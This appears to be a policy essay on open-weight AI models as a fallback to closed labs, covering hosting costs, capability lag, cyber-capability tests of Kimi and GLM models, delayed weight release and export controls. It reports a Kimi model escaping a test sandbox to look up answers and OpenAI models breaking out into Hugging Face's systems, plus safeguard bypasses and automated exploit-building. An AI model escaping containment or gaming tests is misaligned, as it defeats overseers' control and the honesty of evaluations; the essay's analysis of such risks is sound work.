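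*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists other benefits of open-weight models, including private hosting, tailoring a model to a particular job and some kinds of safety research.

The firm also takes over jobs that a lab would otherwise do, such as keeping the service running and containing the model. Containment can fail. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier version, Kimi K3, escaped from a closed test environment in August 2026 to look up a test's answers online.

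Most firms won't run such a model themselves. They will rent it from a hosting company, which gives them only part of the protection:

| | Closed model through a lab's API | Open-weight model from a hosting company | Open-weight model on the firm's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end the service | The lab | The host, though others may offer the same model | Only the firm |
| Who can see the requests | The lab | The host | Only the firm |
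| Who can change the model | The lab | The host, though the firm can compare its answers with the published weights | Only the firm |
| Who makes the next version | The lab | The model's developer | The model's developer |

### The cost of running trillions of parameters

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3.1 Pro is the same model with a lot more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it needs about the same hardware.

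K3.1 Pro's weights fill roughly 1,400 gigabytes if they are compressed fairly heavily, to half a byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a common data-center chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them holds 1,128. K3.1 Pro therefore needs two servers, which leaves some memory for the text it is processing. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, running all 16 chips for a month costs 16 × $3 × 720, or about $34,600.

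*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the price of Moonshot's own API as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the firm's tool reads 20,000 tokens of code and writes a 2,000-token answer, each check costs 6 cents. The firm would need to run about 576,000 checks a month before renting its own chips became cheaper, assuming two servers could handle that load and nobody had to be paid to maintain them. A bank or a ministry might accept the cost of renting for the sake of security, but a five-person firm almost certainly wouldn't.

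Smaller models are easier to run. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would fit on one such server at the same compression. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That lag may be acceptable for everyday programming, but probably not for a firm that looks for security flaws.

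### Hosting companies, licenses and the next version

A host that rents out an open-weight model can close a firm's account, just as Anthropic could. But other hosts offer the same model, and switching hosts is much easier than switching models, since the firm's instructions should keep working and its customers have already approved the model. One host may compress the weights more than another to save money, and so give worse answers. If the firm suspects this, it can compare the host's answers with those from another copy of the model, which isn't possible with Claude.

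Most hosts are also subject to a government's orders. An order to every American host would remove a model from all of them at once, much as customers who bought Fable through the big cloud providers lost access along with everyone else.

K3's license allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, according to TechInformed, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry branding. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The security firm's customers see the model's findings, so its use isn't internal, but the firm is probably too small for the branding rule to apply. Moonshot could sue a firm that broke the license but couldn't switch off the firm's copy. Moonshot has more influence over hosts, and through them over customers who can't afford their own machines.

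A copy of an open-weight model keeps working indefinitely, but it doesn't improve, and its users depend on the developer to publish a better one. Moonshot has no obligation to publish K4. Scientific American notes that OpenAI and Google both offer open-weight models but keep their most capable systems behind services they control. Interconnects, the newsletter on open models, argues that open models are perpetually catching up because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

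### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score for comparing models over long periods. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

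Anyone can now download an American model that scores as well overall as the one the US government pulled from the market in June.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones grows each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so there isn't an obvious trend. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models. Labs may have had private models at these levels earlier, but that doesn't matter much to customers, who can't buy them.

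Scores on well-known tests may overstate how good open models are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months where the test questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what a customer would notice. Epoch AI got a similar impression when it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which the best closed models did well. The newsletter came out on the day Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, so the test presumably used older open models.

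In cybersecurity, open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

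AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than its older ones. The model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to approved organizations in June, though neither completed the hardest network. Judging by those tests, Anthropic's restriction kept this level of ability from the general public for about five months. Anthropic had predicted in June that other labs would need six to twelve months.

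In June the security firm had no way to get a model like Mythos 5, but since November it has been able to rent one without asking Anthropic.

### Whether buyers treat open models as a substitute

People may not switch to a model even if it is a good substitute on paper. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, examines whether customers move to another closed model or to an open one when the price of their closed model rises.

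Lisk's thesis uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a model marketplace, from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely changed in that time, so the thesis groups 53 models into 20 products by developer and tier. It then estimates how separate the open and closed groups are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the split doesn't matter to buyers and values near 1 mean the two groups hardly compete. The estimate is 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87).

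If one of the ten biggest products raised its price by 10%, usage of another product in the same group would rise by about 1.3%, while usage of a product in the other group would rise by less than 0.1%. The effect within a group is about 15 times as strong as the effect between groups, with a wide interval (10 to 49).

This is student work, and some of its assumptions are strong. Lisk has to guess the size of the whole market and sets it at twice OpenRouter's volume, though other guesses left the ratio almost unchanged. A larger problem is that the data end in February 2026, before Kimi K3 existed and before Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens. Buyers may see the two groups as closer now.

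A price rise is also much milder than a ban. Customers who lose Claude altogether have to switch, and Lisk's result suggests they would try another closed model first. That works if the other lab permits their use. If every closed lab forbids it, as with some security work, an open model may be the only option, and customers who have never tried one will be starting from scratch.

### What the Kimi K3 tests found

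The best public evidence on the dangers of a strong open-weight release concerns Kimi K3. Moonshot offered K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

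ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. It has 41 tasks and gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The most serious result is full code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average.

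The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Nobody defends the network, and it was built with a way through, so real companies should be harder to attack. Still, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once somebody has given it access and told it to attack.

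K3 scored far below the best closed models, but the institutes tested those models with their safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers get them with safeguards that block much of this work, whereas K3's safeguards did not block any of the attempted attacks. The scores therefore greatly overstate the advantage a closed model would have given a criminal in July, and K3 might well have been more useful.

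### Stronger models in the autumn

The gap in hacking ability narrowed after that. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques usually got around its safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models, but there is some support from outside the company. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The biology result suggests that weak safeguards aren't confined to hacking.

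Mozilla publishes repairs for Firefox flaws before most users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from these repairs to attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can shorten the delay, but they have to do so for every product, because attackers need only one that is slow to update.

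Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. According to Constantin, a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved far more tasks than K3, which had solved 33.3%. Most of the increase in hacking ability seems to have come with general coding skill, which customers want and Moonshot wasn't going to remove.

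The cuts did meet Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7%. Leaving material out of training is probably also harder to undo than training a model to refuse, since a user would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

Attackers are using such models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. The agency didn't say how many used each, so the report isn't evidence that open weights caused the rise. It also said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses,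 and that the tools let them work faster and more cheaply but gave them no ability a typical attacker would have lacked.

### How much harm does one more release add?

Defenders can use open models too. In July, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the world's open-weight models. Hugging Face fought off the intrusion partly with open-weight models of its own, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its staff didn't need a lab's approval to analyze attack code, and no classifier could mistake them for the attackers. A closed model might refuse a defender's request during an emergency.

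Closed models also get misused. A group used Claude for spying in 2025, but Anthropic was able to catch the group and warn its targets. If the group had used K3.1 Pro on rented machines, the targets would have had to notice the break-in themselves. Open weights therefore remove this early warning, in addition to enabling whatever new attacks the model makes possible. Resold access to closed models preserves some of the warning, since the lab still sees the requests and may eventually find the account behind them.

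The argument that open-weight models make it pointless to restrict closed ones is much stronger now that K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument in June, during the dispute over Fable and Mythos. That looks premature, because a month later K3, which was stronger than any open model available in June, failed all 41 full-exploit tasks. Requiring Anthropic to sell Mythos 5 to any security company would add little risk today beyond what K3.1 Pro has already added, but it would have added a good deal in June. It would also add more risk today if the requirement covered Mythos 5.2, which no open model has matched.

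The same reasoning applies to the open releases themselves. K3.1 Pro adds little if DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is already free to download. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one somebody else published, each can honestly say that its own release makes almost no difference, even as attackers' capabilities grow very quickly. The best open model went from no full exploits in July to matching Mythos 5 on simulated networks by the end of the year. These are different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it's hard to describe that change as no extra harm. A fairer baseline would be what attackers could do if none of the competing developers had released weights that season. No single developer has much reason to use that baseline, so the question probably belongs to governments or to an agreement between labs.

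### Releasing the weights later

A developer could sell a new model through its API for some months before publishing the weights. Meanwhile, it could monitor misuse, and defenders would have time to fix the flaws the model finds.

Moonshot already waits briefly between launching a model as a service and releasing its weights, 11 days for K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro. Even the K3 delay was useful, because the British and American institutes published their assessment four days before the weights came out. Four days would have left little time to act on a bad result. A longer gap would have let Moonshot respond to the tests and given other countries' agencies time to run their own.

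Delaying the release of open weights hurts the people who are meant to have them as a fallback. If Moonshot had held back K3.1 Pro's weights for six months, until May 2027, they would have been about eight months behind the closed frontier on release (64 + 181 = 245 days), and Moonshot would have been the gatekeeper until then. The security firm could have used the model through Moonshot's API, but it could have lost that access in the same way it might lose Claude.

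Delay also works only if defenders use the time, and they haven't used it very well under Project Glasswing, where few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger are recorded as fixed. It also depends on competitors. If Moonshot waits and DeepSeek doesn't, attackers will use DeepSeek, and Moonshot will have lost customers for nothing. A sensible rule would tie the delay to test results, so that a model well below the best open one could be released at once, while one that sets a new high on hacking tests would wait. This is close to what Moonshot says it was aiming for with its training cuts, except that an outside body would do the testing.

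### Relying on Beijing or on Washington

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so a European company that downloads one to escape American control might end up exposed to Chinese control. Woodward and Rogoyski, the Surrey academics who recommend open-weight models as a fallback, think these models are more capable than people assume and also more exposed to politics.

In July 2026, Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, including open-weight ones, in Ministry of Commerce meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stresses that nobody had decided anything. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Jamestown Foundation's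 *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes a government that still encourages open releases while preparing different rules for different kinds of model. It quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, as surprised that Beijing still allowed the open-weight release of a model as capable as K3.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so whatever Beijing is planning had not stopped open-weight releases by then. But the incentive to stop them grows as the models improve, because a government that sees its best models as a military asset will be less willing to let labs release them.

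The US government could also restrict access. According to Constantin, the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the government sanctioned the company, American hosts would probably have to drop Kimi. Firms that rent it from them would lose access, and a large company with American customers might stop using its own copy to avoid the legal risk. Sanctions could therefore take an open-weight model away from law-abiding users while criminals kept their copies, which is the worst combination for both gatekeeping and misuse.

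A firm that doesn't want to depend on China can use Ergo instead. By Raschka's measure, that adds about three months of lag, which is reasonable for a bank but a serious drawback for a company that sells security testing. The firm would still rely on Amazon to publish a successor.

Restrictions of this kind affect future releases, and sometimes hosts, but they can't easily take away a file that somebody already has. Keeping a spare copy is cheap even for the five-person firm. At one byte per parameter, the weights of K3.1 Pro and Ergo together take up about four terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. The firm could store both now, test them through a host every month, and rent machines to run its own copy only if the host and Anthropic both cut it off.
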